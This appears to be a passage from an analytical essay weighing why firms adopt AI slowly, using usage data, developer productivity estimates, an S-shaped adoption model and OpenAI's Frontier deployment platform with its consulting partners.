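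Invoices help to separate these explanations because they are easy to check, but the departments that handle them don't control their own software. Uber had a working invoice system by April 2025, yet in August 2026 the car manufacturer in Roland Berger's article still had only an estimate of what it could save. Immature tools can't explain most of that delay, but the manufacturer's mix of ERP systems probably can.

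The rise in ChatGPT Enterprise use in early 2026 suggests that immature tools had been holding back use. Use rose among old and new customers at the same time, and thousands of companies are unlikely to have reorganised in the same few weeks. OpenAI writes that general office workers had been using agents more since the beginning of the year. But the heaviest users also pulled further ahead of typical firms in those months. If better tools had raised everyone's use by the same proportion, the ratio between the two groups would have stayed the same. Better tools appear to have helped most where firms were ready for them, so the immature-tools and slow-firms explanations may both be right.

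Other evidence suggests that the main obstacle has changed. In the interview, Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them about 20% slower. By April 2026, AI was clearly raising output at the software company that He and colleagues studied, and the obstacle had become review. A firm that was right to wait in early 2025 could have been too slow a year later, at least in programming.

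Use of old capabilities has also kept growing. The rate of AI use measured by the Census Bureau rose during 2026, and workers mostly use generative AI for writing and editing, which needs no recent model. Many of the new adopters were therefore probably not waiting for a better model. Late adoption of something that already worked is equally consistent with slow firms and with a normal pace, and those two explanations differ mainly in whether the firms are to blame.

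AI developers are an interesting test because they have the newest models and staff who want to use them. Amodei estimated in February 2026 that coding models made Anthropic's work 15–20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier, although some of its engineers no longer wrote any code themselves. This was a rough guess, and the speedup is probably larger now. Still, coding sped up much more than the work as a whole, probably because the other steps still took time, which would slow down any firm, rather than because of corporate inertia.

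The last comparison, between a normal pace and a fast one, is the hardest to make this early. Economists have described adoption with S-shaped curves since Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn, as Fink and colleagues recount. On such a curve, with a ceiling of M per cent, a starting share of 3% and a growth coefficient of 0.5 a year, the share after t years is

M / (1 + ((M − 3) / 3) · e^(−0.5t))

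Suppose that people now use AI for 3% of working time and that this share will eventually level off at either 30% or 90%. After two years the share would be 7.0% in the first case and 7.7% in the second, a difference that a survey could hardly detect. After five years the shares would be 17% and 27%, and after ten years 28% and 75%. Fast growth today is therefore compatible with either ceiling. Large productivity gains across many industries within a few years would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI's effects will take decades. The reports from most executives so far are consistent with their view, but they are also consistent with a J-curve in which the gains are about to arrive.

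### Developers that help with the installation

Developers are trying to shorten the delay by doing more of the integration themselves. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, described OpenAI as "also a deployment company" in *The next phase of enterprise AI* (2026). She wrote that its staff had worked directly with hundreds of large enterprises to integrate agents and had built what they learned into the Frontier platform. Companies use the platform to connect agents to their systems and set what each agent may do.

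OpenAI has also recruited partners to help through its Frontier Alliances, including McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini, and suppliers of data and cloud services such as Snowflake and Amazon Web Services. McKinsey, whose survey is a main source on agents in large companies, therefore has a business connection with a company that sells them. OpenAI is building software with Amazon that lets agents keep track of earlier work. Although keeping notes is not the same as acquiring a skill, this partly answers Patel's complaint, since an agent could look up a past correction.

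Dresser named Oracle, State Farm and Uber as Frontier customers but gave no figures for what they had gained, although Lightcap had said that OpenAI would judge the platform by business outcomes rather than seats sold. OpenAI's December 2025 report, which predates Frontier, does include results, but they are hard to interpret. At BBVA in Mexico, an assistant that answers branches' questions about who may sign for a company handles more than 9,000 queries a year. It freed the equivalent of three full-time employees for other work, a clear gain but a tiny one for a bank with 120,000 staff. The home-improvement chain Lowe's reported that online visitors who used its AI adviser were more than twice as likely to buy. People who ask about a product are probably closer to buying it anyway, so the adviser may account for only part of the difference.

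Deployment teams will shorten the lag for many firms only if what they learn at one customer is useful at the next. Dresser's plan depends on this, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the learning to start over in each organisation. Connectors, permission settings and test methods should carry over from one bank to another, but what a team learns about one bank's conflicting records and unwritten rules will not. Such records and rules are why JPMorganChase's staff had to do so much checking before they could connect a data source. If Dresser is right, OpenAI's teams should need far less time at their tenth bank than at their first.
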